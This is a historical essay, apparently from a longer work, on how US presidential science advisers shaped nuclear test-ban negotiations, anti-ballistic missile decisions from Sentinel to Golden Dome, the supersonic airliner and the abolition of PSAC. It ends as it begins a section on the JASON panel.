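Pressure to stop nuclear testing had been growing since March 1954, when Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific, yielded 15 megatons, nearly twice what its designers expected. Its fallout sickened the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Eisenhower was interested in a test ban, but his technical advice came largely through Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, who opposed one. In June 1955 he met Strauss, Lawrence and Teller, who all argued against a ban. Teller told him that ending tests would be "a crime against humanity". Greene (2015), in *Captive of a Scientific‐Technological Elite*, argues that a group of such opponents monopolised the technical conclusions for the first half of Eisenhower's presidency and held him back.

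The scientists around Rabi were cautious at first about halting nuclear tests. When they discussed testing with Eisenhower on 29 October 1957, he wanted the rival groups of scientists brought together to settle whether tests could escape detection. Rabi replied that his group was recommending only a study of a halt, according to the *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* by Goodpaster (1957), Eisenhower's staff secretary.

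Hans Bethe, a Cornell physicist and PSAC member, chaired the study. His group included people from both nuclear weapons laboratories, the Air Force, the Atomic Energy Commission and the CIA, and they all signed the report. They thought that about 70 monitoring stations in the Soviet Union and China, along with mobile inspection teams and occasional overflights, would make cheating risky except with small underground explosions. In *Transmittal of Report*, Killian (1958) was careful to point out to the National Security Council that the group had not addressed whether to stop testing.

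PSAC answered that question itself less than two weeks later. It met at an air force base in Puerto Rico from 8 to 10 April 1958 and, with one member dissenting, recommended a halt to testing. According to an internal account of its work, in a document collection published by the human rights organisation ICAAD, the committee reasoned that the United States was ahead in weapons technology and that an agreement would preserve that lead for at least several years. It therefore concluded that the country should seek one as soon as it had finished that year's main series of tests. The committee made this case on military grounds, although Rabi, now a member, had called the hydrogen bomb evil in 1949.

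### The Conference of Experts

The Soviet Union had announced at the end of March that it was suspending its tests. Eisenhower proposed that scientists from both sides first work out how to monitor a ban. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had dismissed such talks as a delaying tactic but agreed in May, and the Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. James Fisk of PSAC led the Western delegation. The other two senior Americans were Robert Bacher, a PSAC member who moderately favoured a ban, and Lawrence, who opposed one.

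Tests above ground were fairly easy to detect. They produce a pressure wave, a radio pulse and radioactive debris, and the experts agreed that a network of posts could use these to identify explosions as small as one kiloton, the force of a thousand tons of TNT. (The Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons.) From a distance, a deep underground test can be detected only by its seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. The main way to tell the two apart was by the direction in which the ground first moved. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, while an earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others. The experts therefore wanted at least five stations to get a clear reading of the first movement from each event.

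*Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, which Scoville wrote for the CIA after taking part in the talks, describes how Western and Soviet scientists settled the size of the monitoring network. The Western side calculated that policing underground tests down to one kiloton would take about 650 posts worldwide. The Soviet side proposed 100. The Western scientists then suggested aiming for five kilotons, which by their criteria needed 160 to 170 posts on land. The Soviet scientists thought 130 would be enough but accepted the Western figure. Between 15 and 20 of the posts would be in the Soviet Union, each with 30 or more staff. Each year there would still be 20 to 100 events as large as a five-kiloton explosion that the network could not distinguish from one, and inspectors would have to visit the sites.

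Scoville came home believing that the Soviet Union did not intend to cheat, because its delegates had pressed for the more sensitive network, which would be harder to evade. He predicted that Moscow would openly abandon a moratorium before it risked being caught in a secret test, and in 1961 it openly resumed testing. But the experts had not settled who would staff the posts or how an international body would decide to send inspectors.

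Eisenhower announced the day after the conference that the United States would stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union did too. Strauss, who had recently left the Atomic Energy Commission, had tried to talk him out of it. According to Strauss's own note of their meeting, Eisenhower objected that the commission's position "offered no prospect except an arms race into the indefinite future." Negotiations on a treaty opened on 31 October.

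### New data and bigger numbers

The Geneva experts had based their estimates for underground explosions on a single test, a 1.7-kiloton shot called Rainier. In October 1958, five underground explosions in the American Hardtack II series produced useful seismic records. The Air Force office that monitored foreign tests concluded that small explosions would be much harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the experts had thought. PSAC published the gist of this finding on 5 January 1959, although it damaged the treaty the committee wanted. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles expected the Soviets to see this as a breach of faith, and for months they refused to discuss the new data.

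The dispute was over how large a tremor a given explosion would cause, how many earthquakes of that size happen each year, and how many of those the network would fail to identify. When Soviet, American and British scientists met in November and December 1959 to review the data, they disagreed starting with the first estimate. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* gives the two sides' formulas, in which M is seismic magnitude and Y is the explosion's yield in kilotons. The magnitudes in the table follow from these formulas.

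| | American scientists | Soviet scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | M = 3.65 + log Y | M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y |
| Magnitude of a 1-kiloton test | 3.65 | 4.2 |
| Magnitude of a 5-kiloton test | 4.35 | 4.67 |
| Magnitude of a 20-kiloton test | 4.95 | 5.07 |
| Earthquakes a year, worldwide, larger than a 1-kiloton test | 25,000 | 3,000 |

The formulas nearly agree for large explosions but differ by about half a unit for the smallest. Earthquakes become roughly ten times as common with each unit down the scale, so half a unit changes the number of similar-sized earthquakes by a factor of about three and a half. This explains nearly all of the gap between the American figure of 25,000 and the first Soviet figure of 7,400. The Geneva experts had used 10,000, and the Soviets later cut their own figure to 3,000.

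Each side had technical reasons for its choices. The Soviets excluded readings from stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from the explosion, where they considered magnitudes unreliable, and complained about the American seismograph. The Americans used all the readings and accused the Soviets of bad statistics. Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality, even though the Americans disagreed among themselves about a test ban. The data were sparse enough for honest people to reach the conclusions that suited their governments. Barth found no instructions to the Americans to stress disagreement, and no evidence that the Soviets disbelieved their own arguments.

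The Soviets were right that the Air Force had greatly overestimated how many small earthquakes occur in the Soviet Union. Some of the Air Force's own scientists had doubts, but the work was so secret that establishing the error took several years, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). Access to classified information was one of PSAC's great advantages, but in this case secrecy hid the mistake from the outside seismologists most likely to catch it.

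Physicists at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the Air Force, raised a separate problem. At Teller's suggestion, they had calculated in 1958 that setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity could weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. A bomb packed tightly into rock crushes the rock around it and sends out a strong wave. In a big enough cavity, the pressure would fall before it reached the walls, and the rock would mostly flex. With the full reduction, a 300-kiloton test would look like a one-kiloton test, and the network would probably miss it or mistake it for a small earthquake.

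At the 1959 talks, Albert Latter, a RAND physicist who opposed a test ban, and Bethe, who wanted one, both defended the theory that setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity would weaken its seismic signal. Bethe's support counts for more than Latter's because he had an obvious motive to play the theory down. A Soviet scientist replied that a cavity might even strengthen the signal. Whether anyone could dig such a hole unnoticed was a separate question.

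### How many inspections?

Because seismographs could not identify every suspicious event, the argument moved to how many of them inspectors could visit. Khrushchev suggested in May 1959 that the two sides agree on a fixed yearly number, which should not be large. In June senior American officials discussed 100 a year, and John McCone, Strauss's successor at the Atomic Energy Commission, thought even that was not quite enough. By the early 1960s the usual American figure was 20, meant to cover a fifth of the unidentified events on Soviet territory, and the usual Soviet figure was three.

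The chance of inspecting the site of a hidden test depended as much on the number of unidentified seismic events as on the number of inspections. Suppose there are 100 such events a year and inspectors choose among them at random. With 20 inspections, a single hidden test has a 20 per cent chance of a visit, and a series of five tests has about a 67 per cent chance of at least one. With three inspections, those chances fall to 3 per cent and 14 per cent. The chance of proving a violation would be lower, since inspectors might have to drill hundreds of feet to find radioactive material, though good intelligence about where to look would raise it. If there were only 50 unidentified events, ten inspections would give the same odds as 20 among 100.

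How reliably a monitoring system had to detect secret tests was a political judgement. Christian Herter, who succeeded Dulles, thought an imperfect system would be enough if it deterred cheating, and told colleagues that Eisenhower agreed. McCone called this a "new concept". In March 1961 Wiesner and the chemist Glenn Seaborg, who now chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, disagreed about inspections, though neither disputed the other's seismology. Seaborg wanted the number of inspections to rise with the number of earthquakes, without an upper limit. Wiesner replied that any inspections would be a powerful deterrent and that one secret test would not matter much.

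The two sides eventually came close to agreeing on how many inspections to allow. The Soviets withdrew their offer of inspections in late 1961, but by the end of 1962 Khrushchev was again open to two or three. American officials thought eight to ten would be enough, and Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five if the two sides could agree on how inspectors would work, but they never did. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet position was. If so, better seismology could have overcome his objection only by removing the need for inspectors.

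### Two presidents and their divided experts

Teller remained the most prominent opponent of a ban. He argued that the United States needed tests to develop small battlefield and defensive weapons, and that the Soviet Union could keep testing secretly underground. He also attacked his opponents' motives. According to a December 1958 memo by Strauss, also in the ICAAD collection, he complained that Rabi, Bethe and Bacher, the "prime movers of test suspension", had bitterly opposed the hydrogen bomb. This described their politics fairly but had no bearing on whether their seismology was right, and Bethe had defended the theory that a tester could muffle an explosion. The weapons scientists were also divided. Carson Mark of Los Alamos disputed Teller's early claims about muffling.

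Eisenhower had asked in October 1957 that the factions work together, and both Bethe's group and the Geneva delegation included opponents of a ban. His aides also heard the laboratory directors separately. This produced agreement on a surprising number of technical points but could not settle what to do, and Eisenhower himself decided to suspend tests. He was less decisive about the terms of a treaty. Snead (2008), in *Review of Eisenhower, Science Advice, and the Nuclear Test-Ban Debate, 1945-1963*, reports that Greene, though sympathetic to Eisenhower, faults him for not providing leadership that might have changed the outcome.

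Kennedy inherited the same dispute. In March 1961 a panel under Fisk reported to his administration that no known method could identify an underground nuclear explosion from seismic signals alone. The panel added that technical issues should not control the decision, and that existing American warheads could already destroy Soviet cities several times over. John McCloy, Kennedy's disarmament adviser, took the report as support for a ban. A week later RAND issued a reply, reviewed by Teller and co-written by Richard Latter, who had sat on Fisk's panel. Latter and his co-authors agreed that some tests were undetectable but argued that the Soviets could discover weaknesses in American forces by cheating. They recommended banning only tests that could be adequately monitored. Kennedy and his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, sided with the supporters of a ban. McNamara argued that having no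 treaty was riskier for the United States than having one with some cheating.

### A treaty without underground tests

In the spring of 1960 the negotiators were close to a treaty that would have banned all but small underground tests, with a temporary moratorium on those. They still had to settle the length of that moratorium and the number of inspections, and the leaders were due to meet in Paris in May. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down a U-2, the spy plane that Killian's panel had recommended, and the negotiators lost their chance of a treaty that spring. The existing moratorium on testing lasted until September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed tests during a crisis over Berlin and the United States followed.

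Eisenhower regretted leaving office without a test-ban treaty. In *Eisenhower, Science Advice, and the Nuclear Test-Ban Debate, 1945-1963*, Greene (2006) treats this regret as evidence that he had really wanted one. Greene disagrees with historians who think the administration never seriously sought an agreement.

A treaty that still allowed underground tests could avoid the argument about inspections. Tests in the atmosphere send debris across borders, and sound from an underwater explosion can travel 10,000 kilometres through the ocean. Satellites were expected to detect explosions in space. Each country could therefore watch for violations from outside the other's territory, without agreeing on an earthquake count or admitting inspectors. Such a treaty would also stop nearly all the fallout, which was the public's main worry.

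Opponents of a full test ban had been among the first to promote a partial one. Teller proposed a limited moratorium in July 1958. In January 1959 McCone suggested banning atmospheric tests and allowing underground ones until the two sides had solved the problem of verification. Dulles said this was politically impossible, but Eisenhower offered the Soviets a version that April. They rejected it because they wanted a complete ban, and Kennedy's officials later offered it again.

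Khrushchev dropped his opposition to a partial test ban in 1963. The Cuban missile crisis of the previous October had frightened the American and Soviet governments, Kennedy made a conciliatory speech in June, and Khrushchev was quarrelling with China, which a treaty would help to isolate. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 5 August. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Joint Chiefs of Staff accepted it in return for commitments on continued testing and better monitoring. Teller opposed it, although it resembled his earlier fallback position, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. The United States and the Soviet Union continued to develop weapons through underground tests, and governments did not conclude a ban on all tests until 1996.

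### What the scientists changed

PSAC's greatest influence was on the questions officials asked about a test ban. Before 1958 they mostly argued about whether a halt would hurt the weapons programme, and the people running that programme supplied the answer. Bethe's study and PSAC's recommendation led them to ask whether a ban could be verified and which country it would favour. This change helped supporters of a ban at first, but it later helped opponents, because every new doubt about seismology became a reason to wait. Paul Rubinson, a historian whom Bridger discusses, blames the advisers for this. He thinks Oppenheimer's case had scared them off moral arguments and left them dependent on technical ones they couldn't win. Bridger replies that the strongest moral argument was about fallout, which underground tests mostly avoid, so it could never have secured a complete ban.

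PSAC probably also influenced the decision to suspend tests in 1958, though historians disagree about how. Bridger considers its members "arguably responsible" for the administration's support for a moratorium. Zuoyue Wang's 2008 history of the committee, *In Sputnik's Shadow*, and Herken's *A Vested Interest in This Field* also give it a large part in the move towards a ban. Greene thinks Eisenhower had wanted a ban since 1954, in which case PSAC did not need to persuade him. On that view, PSAC helped mainly by breaking Strauss's hold on technical advice, after which disagreement among scientists made it hard to negotiate effectively.

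These accounts are more compatible than they look. The Soviet suspension and the outcry over fallout might have pushed Eisenhower to halt testing even without PSAC, but he would have had to overrule nearly all his technical advice, which he had been unwilling to do for three years. Even if he already wanted a ban, PSAC had a real influence on the decision by making it possible for him to act on that wish.

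The scientists had much less effect on the 1963 decision. Wiesner pushed for a complete ban and helped to get the limited treaty ratified, but the treaty became possible because Khrushchev accepted terms that the Americans had been offering since 1959. *Comprehensive Test Ban*, an official history by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, attributes the failure to get a complete ban to the disagreement over verifying underground tests. This is partly right, but the two sides had come within a few inspections of each other, and the remaining obstacle was mostly distrust.

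The President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) supplied many of the reasons officials gave for a test ban, especially the claim that halting tests would preserve an American lead. Its effect on how the government carried out the policy took longer. Nobody built the monitoring network that experts had proposed at Geneva. But in 1959 a PSAC panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner looked for ways to restore the network's performance without adding staffed posts, and called for broad basic research in seismology. In the early 1960s the Defense Department increased funding for the field more than thirtyfold. By the early 2000s monitors had a high probability of detecting any test above one kiloton. The Geneva experts had given up on that threshold for underground explosions.

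## Missile defence and the end of the presidential committee, 1967 to now

PSAC also advised presidents on whether to build an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system, a network of radars and interceptors to destroy missiles in flight. In November 1957, less than two months after Sputnik, the Army proposed one at a cost of nearly $7 billion. Eisenhower consulted his new committee and refused on the grounds that the technology was inadequate. Kennedy attacked that refusal in his 1960 campaign, but after he took office his science advisers quickly persuaded him to refuse as well. Primack and von Hippel tell this history in their chapter *Invoking the Experts*. By late 1966 the pressure to build one was harder to resist. The Soviet Union was building a missile defence around Moscow, and the Senate had voted $167.9 million towards an American one, which the administration had not requested and did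 not spend.

### What the advisers told Johnson

On 4 January 1967 President Johnson met the Joint Chiefs of Staff, all four past and present presidential science advisers, and the three people who had directed research at the Pentagon. McNamara, who opposed deployment, had arranged for the scientists to come. The minutes by Johnson's aide Walt Rostow, *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967*, record three options. The first was to do nothing. The second was to build a "thin" system to stop a few Chinese missiles or an accidental launch, for $4.2 billion plus a likely overrun of 25 to 50 per cent. The third, which the Chiefs wanted, was to defend 25 cities against a Soviet attack. The official estimate for this was $13 billion, but McNamara expected it to cost $40 billion over ten years.

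Five of the scientists gave opinions. They all opposed the large system but were less united on the thin one.

| | Large system, against the Soviet Union | Thin system |
|---|---|---|
| Killian | "Extremely dangerous" | Not persuaded of the need, but the most sensible choice if politics required something |
| Kistiakowsky | Would speed up the arms race and end hope of arms control | The same effects, only slower, and China could get round it |
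| Wiesner | Would lead to more deaths in a nuclear war | Unnecessary, because China was already easy to deter |
| Donald Hornig, the serving adviser | Not feasible | Not needed against China, but he would tend to support one if it helped negotiations |
| Herbert York, formerly of the Pentagon | Would put more American lives at risk each year | Do nothing for now and continue research |

Wiesner had spent much of his career designing defences against aircraft and missiles, but he told Johnson he now thought the offence would always win. Johnson said in summary that the Chiefs wanted a full system and the scientists said no, but that a thin system might help in talks with Moscow. McNamara agreed that it might, but warned that once the government started building, it would be virtually impossible to stop.

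On 14 September Richard Nixon, preparing to run for president, promised to make missile defence an issue in the 1968 election. Four days later McNamara announced a thin system aimed at China, called Sentinel, in a speech that mostly argued against missile defence. He named the seven scientists and said they had unanimously opposed a defence against Soviet attack. Primack and von Hippel accuse him of telling half the truth, saying that all of them except John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, had opposed the Chinese-oriented system too. Rostow's minutes suggest this accusation is slightly too strong. Killian and Hornig had both left room for a thin system, and the minutes record no opinion from Foster or his predecessor, Harold Brown.

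The scientists failed to prevent deployment, which Johnson probably approved for electoral reasons. They may have helped to keep the system small, but Johnson would probably have chosen a small one anyway, because McNamara already opposed a large system and Johnson could hardly have paid for one during the Vietnam War.

### Why attack is cheaper than defence

In March 1968 Bethe and Garwin made the technical case against Sentinel in *Scientific American*. They argued that any country able to build an intercontinental missile could also build the simple devices needed to get it past Sentinel.

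Their argument depends on how such a missile flies. A later article in Scientific American divides the flight into four phases. In the first, a booster carries the missile above the atmosphere. In the second, a small vehicle called a bus releases the warheads one after another. It can also release decoys, empty balloons, balloons with warheads inside them, and chaff, which is wire that reflects radar. In the third, all of these coast through space together, and in the fourth they fall back into the atmosphere. In space a balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead, because there is no air to slow it. Once they reenter the atmosphere, air slows the balloon more than the warhead, but by then the defender has perhaps a minute left and can protect only a small area.

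Sentinel's long-range interceptor, Spartan, had to intercept warheads in space, while they were still among decoys. Its short-range interceptor, Sprint, could be used after the atmosphere had stripped the decoys away. Bethe therefore accepted Sprints for guarding missile silos and mainly criticized Spartan, according to Time's *The ABM*.

Suppose that 1,000 warheads are on their way and the defence fires one interceptor at each, with a 95 per cent chance of destroying it. Even on this generous assumption, about 50 warheads get through, enough to destroy the country's largest cities. Firing two interceptors at each warhead would reduce the expected number to 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 2.5, but only if the failures are independent. They may well have a common cause. A nuclear explosion at high altitude can black out the radars that guide all the interceptors, and a decoy that fools the first interceptor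 will probably fool the second.

If the attacker adds nine convincing decoys for each warhead, the defender faces 10,000 objects that look alike and still has only 1,000 interceptors. Fired at random, these will engage about 100 real warheads and destroy 95, so 905 get through. To bring that number back down to 50, the defender needs 9,000 more interceptors, each with its own rocket and guidance, while the attacker has added only 9,000 light decoys that need to look like warheads. As long as each addition to the attack costs less than the defence needed to cancel it, a defender who only matches the attacker's spending will fall behind. The United States had already started to use this advantage by developing missiles that each carried several warheads, to overwhelm any Soviet defence.

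A defence is much more likely to succeed against a small attack. If ten warheads arrive without decoys and each interceptor has a 95 per cent chance of stopping its target, the chance of stopping all ten is about 60 per cent with one shot at each warhead and about 97.5 per cent with two independent shots. Supporters of a thin system therefore had a respectable case, provided the attacker could not make good decoys.

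### The Senate hearings and the tied vote

Until 1969 Congress had mostly pressed presidents to build missile defences. The Senate Armed Services Committee's 1968 hearings included no opponents of the administration's plan. In response, Senator William Fulbright set up a subcommittee under Albert Gore. In March 1969 it heard Bethe, Killian, Kistiakowsky and York argue that the system was easy to penetrate and likely to provoke the Soviet Union.

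Nixon, now president, announced his own plan on 14 March. He kept Sentinel's equipment, renamed the system Safeguard and moved the sites away from cities, where suburban residents had objected to nuclear weapons nearby. Its main purpose was now to protect American missile silos.

The administration had difficulty finding independent scientists who supported the plan. Fulbright challenged Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, to name some, and Laird sent eight names. Gore invited four of them, but one declined because his opinions would be "dangerously unqualified". Teller, the physicist Eugene Wigner and the geophysicist Gordon MacDonald testified for deployment but did not try to rebut the technical objections. Teller and Wigner mainly hoped Safeguard would lead to a defence of the whole population, which Nixon had just ruled out.

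Laird's deputy, David Packard, then named the Stanford physicist Wolfgang Panofsky as an outsider he had talked to during the administration's review. Panofsky testified two days later that he and Packard had met by accident at an airport and talked for about half an hour. Panofsky thought the decision to deploy Safeguard was unwise. Packard later disclosed in written answers that the Pentagon had consulted PSAC three days after Nixon's announcement.

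On 6 August 1969 the Senate divided 50 to 50 on an amendment to block Safeguard. Vice President Spiro Agnew voted against it, though the tie alone would have defeated it. The next year Foster told the senators that a committee under Lawrence O'Neill had found that the equipment would do the job the Pentagon wanted. Two of the committee's members, Marvin Goldberger and Sidney Drell, wrote to say that it had not found this. Goldberger called Safeguard "spherically senseless", meaning senseless from any direction. The O'Neill report, which the Pentagon released in July 1970, showed that the committee thought a more cost-effective defence of the silos could be designed, and had not agreed on whether Safeguard would work against China.

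The scientists lost the vote, but support for missile defence in the Senate had fallen. Three years earlier, senators had offered money for it without being asked. The suburban protests and the Vietnam War contributed to the change by making senators more willing to challenge the Pentagon, but the scientists supplied nearly all the technical objections, and the debate increasingly focused on those. Herman Kahn, a strategist who favoured missile defence, complained that about 90 per cent of the scientists who normally spoke in public on defence opposed it. He had a point that the public discussion was one-sided, though the administration's witnesses could have answered the technical objections and did not.

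### How the argument reached Moscow

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in May 1972, limited each country to two defended areas, with up to 100 interceptors in each. A 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one area. The treaty deliberately left nearly all of both populations undefended, so that neither side would need more missiles to be sure of retaliating.

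This was the arms controllers' reasoning, and Adler argues in *The emergence of cooperation* that American experts carried it to the Soviet Union. They had several opportunities. In early 1964 Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann gave a paper on missile defence and the arms race in India at a meeting of the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both blocs discussed disarmament. From 1965 a smaller Soviet-American group, centred on the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty, met for ten years. In June 1967 McNamara made the case directly to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, and the National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability during Middle Cold War* (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused".

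Soviet leaders had to change their position more than the Americans did to accept limits on missile defence. McNamara told Johnson in January 1967 that the Soviet Union had spent two and a half times as much as the United States on defence and had an "almost theological desire to protect Moscow". Yet in 1972 the Soviet Union agreed to limit itself to a token system.

Adler lists other Soviet motives. Soviet leaders thought the United States was ahead in the technology and saw that missiles with multiple warheads were coming. They wanted to fix their new equality with the Americans in writing, improve relations with the West and save money. Supporters of Safeguard could also argue that Moscow had more reason to negotiate once the United States was building its own system, a possibility Killian and Hornig had both allowed for in 1967.

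Adler's account is most convincing on the form of the agreement. The Soviet Union may have wanted a deal to save money or avoid losing a race, but that doesn't explain why both governments chose to limit defences, which sound harmless. American scientists had worked out why defences were dangerous and had been explaining it to Soviet colleagues for eight years. They probably changed what both governments were debating and gave them their reasons, and they deserve part of the credit for the decision. They also influenced what the governments built. The United States completed only one Safeguard site, in North Dakota, and shut it within months.

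### The supersonic airliner

While senators were debating Safeguard, some of the same scientists were helping to defeat another of Nixon's programmes, the supersonic airliner that Kennedy had committed the government to developing in 1963. *The Supersonic Transport*, another chapter by Primack and von Hippel, describes how the design departed from its original specifications. Kennedy's proposal was for a 350,000-pound plane, and it compared a sonic boom of 2.5 pounds per square foot to thunder or an explosion at close range. By 1969 the design weighed 750,000 pounds, and its boom during acceleration would reach 3.5 pounds per square foot.

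Nixon commissioned two reviews early in 1969. The one by senior officials was very unfavourable, and the one by a panel of outside experts under Garwin recommended ending the programme. Nixon approved the programme that September and tried to keep both reviews confidential. His science adviser, Lee DuBridge, had opposed the subsidy in March 1969, but a year later he told Congress that he had come to share the president's faith in American industry. He explained his position to one congressman by saying "I am a soldier."

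Garwin responded differently when congressional committees invited him to testify. He described how the government had rewritten the contract each time Boeing missed a target, and said the plane would be as loud as 50 jumbo jets taking off together. He did not release his panel's report, which stayed secret until long after the dispute. Much of the public campaign came from William Shurcliff, a physicist with no inside access. He ran the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom from his home in the evenings and mailed newsletters to about 4,000 members.

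In 1970 the House passed the aircraft programme's funding by only 176 votes to 172, and in December the Senate rejected it by 52 to 41. Both houses ended the project a few months later. Primack and von Hippel think Congress did so mainly because it had better uses for the money, and that testimony that the aircraft was premature and barely economic finally persuaded it. Without the scientists the project would probably have lasted longer. Congress had approved the funding by large margins in 1969, when the official review was already public but hardly anyone was campaigning on it.

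### Why Nixon abolished the committee

In the autumn of 1972, PSAC's members met to discuss how to improve their relations with the president, and learned that their committee was to be abolished. "We've been fired," said Luis Alvarez, who had lobbied for the hydrogen bomb in 1949, as he came out. Guy Stever, then director of the National Science Foundation, describes the meeting in his memoir, *In War and Peace* (2002). Edward David, DuBridge's successor as science adviser, resigned on 3 January 1973. On 26 January Nixon announced a reorganisation that also abolished the White House science office. The office's civilian duties went to the National Science Foundation and its military ones to the National Security Council and the Pentagon. Congress had 60 days to object but did not.

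Bridger attributes PSAC's abolition to the public dissent of a few advisers over missile defence and the airliner. Stever agrees that this dissent was an immediate reason but considers it too simple as a full explanation. Under Eisenhower, PSAC had been almost the only source of advice on national security inside the White House. Kennedy's aide McGeorge Bundy then built up the National Security Council staff, which took over the subjects where physicists had most authority. This left PSAC with a wider range of subjects, such as food and the environment, on which it could less often give a clear technical answer. Johnson's staff also lost confidence in the scientists during the Vietnam War. Primack and von Hippel date the decline to 1967, when the fear that had followed Sputnik was gone and Johnson overruled his advisers on missile defence.

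The dissent came mostly from former members. The administration had asked current members not to voice their almost unanimous opposition to Safeguard publicly, and most of them complied. Nixon's reorganisation plan abolished the science office, and David lost his place in the White House even though he had loyally campaigned for the airliner. The same plan abolished the National Aeronautics and Space Council and the Office of Emergency Preparedness, which suggests that Nixon was also cutting back White House offices more generally after his re-election.

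But Nixon particularly disliked PSAC. When Stever told Nixon's aides that the government still needed something like it, they said that was out of the question, and he found that even its name was "anathema" to them. The dissent probably explains why Nixon wanted to be rid of the committee, and its long decline explains why he could do it with almost no political damage. An Eisenhower-era PSAC, with a monopoly on technical advice about missiles, would have been much harder to remove.

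### Reagan's announcement and the physicists' reply

Congress created a new White House science office in 1976, but without a committee of comparable standing to the former presidential one. Bridger writes that later advisers came increasingly from military and industrial work, and that officials often expected them to approve decisions already made.

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan announced a research programme, soon named the Strategic Defense Initiative, to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". A few aides had prepared the announcement in secret. Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, learned of it only days before, and there had been little outside review of whether the goal was achievable. Few outsiders were involved, though one was Teller, who had been urging Reagan to fund new defensive weapons. In 1957, by contrast, Eisenhower had consulted PSAC before answering the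 Army.

Scientists attacked the plan on technical and moral grounds, and some refused its research money. The American Physical Society, the main professional body for American physicists, produced the most thorough technical response. It assembled a group with access to secret data to study lasers and particle beams, the programme's most ambitious weapons. The group reported in 1987 that these needed to improve by a factor of at least 100 in power and beam quality before anyone could seriously consider them for missile defence, and that just learning whether they could work would take a decade or more of intensive research.

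By then the programme was four years old. That September the Pentagon approved a first stage built around interceptors that would collide with their targets, but it had been moving in that direction before the study came out. The older cost argument had more visible influence. In 1985 the administration accepted a rule proposed by Paul Nitze, one of its arms negotiators, that a defence should be cheaper to expand than the missiles needed to overcome it. Nitze was an unlikely source for the rule, since in the 1960s, according to Adler, he had called an article by Wiesner and York on the limits of military technology "outrageous". The programme never met Nitze's condition, and the government deployed none of the programme's weapons against Soviet missiles.

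### Golden Dome

President George W. Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002. He wanted a limited defence against countries such as North Korea, an aim that later administrations largely kept (Trachtenberg, 2025, *Defending America*). The resulting system, Ground-based Midcourse Defense, is designed to hit warheads in space, where Spartan would have had to find them among decoys. A 2022 study for the American Physical Society concluded that the system could not be relied on against even a limited nuclear attack and probably would not become reliable within 15 years (Thomas, 2022, *Physicists Argue US ICBM Defenses are Unreliable*). The Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency disagreed (Breaking Defense, 2022, *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats*).

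On 27 January 2025 President Trump ordered plans for a far more ambitious system, later named Golden Dome, to stop missiles from any adversary, including Russia and China. The following month the Society published *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense*, in which Lamb, Grego and colleagues (2025) considered only the easier problem of a North Korean attack. They again found that the existing system could handle only the simplest attacks by a few unsophisticated missiles, and expected this to remain true for 15 years.

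They also examined interceptors in orbit, which could strike a missile while its booster was still burning and before it released any decoys. Satellites in low orbit keep moving, so at any moment nearly all of them are too far away to reach a solid-fuelled missile in the roughly three minutes that it burns. The group calculated that countering ten North Korean missiles launched together would take about 16,000 interceptors. Each missile North Korea added to the salvo would require the United States to put about 1,600 more in orbit. Cheaper rocket launches would lower the cost of deploying the interceptors but would not reduce the number needed.

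Golden Dome's defenders mostly argue about what the country needs. The Heritage Foundation (2025), a conservative research institute, wants defences against any missile threat to the homeland, including small attacks meant to frighten Americans and influence their government's decisions. The American Foreign Policy Council's *Defense Dossier* (2025) argues that the United States can now build a comprehensive system, and that the remaining question is whether it will choose to before deterrence fails.

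The argument about small attacks is the better of the two. A defence that stops five missiles out of six could discourage an enemy from firing one or two as a threat, even if it would be hopeless against hundreds. But the physicists studied almost exactly this case and doubted that the existing system could stop such an attack. Showing that feasibility is settled would require tests against realistic decoys, and the record of Israel's Iron Dome, which inspired Trump's order, doesn't fill that gap. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* cites a claimed success rate of 80 to 90 per cent for Iron Dome, but against short-range rockets, which are slower and don't release decoys in space. The Union opposes Trump's programme and employs Laura Grego, a co-chair of the physicists' report. People from the Los Alamos and Livermore weapons laboratories also helped write that report.

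On 20 May 2025 Trump announced that he had selected a design, which would cost $175 billion and be operational before the end of his term, according to Science News' *Trump's 'Golden Dome' plan has a major obstacle*. The plan included interceptors in space. *Dome of Delusion* (Moric, 2025) reports an initial allocation of $25 billion. The physicists' report came too late to affect the original order and did not stop the government from choosing space-based interceptors three months later. It gave the programme's critics a figure to use, much as Garwin had with his 50 jumbo jets, but Garwin was speaking to a Congress about to vote on whether to continue the project he was criticising.

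## The JASON panel and the end of US nuclear testing, 1992 to now

The 1963 treaty allowed underground tests, and the United States continued them until 1992. A permanent end to testing depended on whether old warheads would stay reliable without it. PSAC no longer existed, but JASON could still advise on the question, and in 1995 it told the government that the small tests some officials wanted to keep had little value.

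### A panel that chooses its own members

JASON's members elect their own successors, whereas the government appoints the members of an official advisory committee. Most are academics, mainly physicists, who keep their university posts and do much of their JASON work in a summer study. They hold security clearances, and about half of what they write is classified. The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit, manages the group under a government contract. According to an official cited in *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* (Aftergood, 2019), any agency could commission a study by adding an order to that contract.

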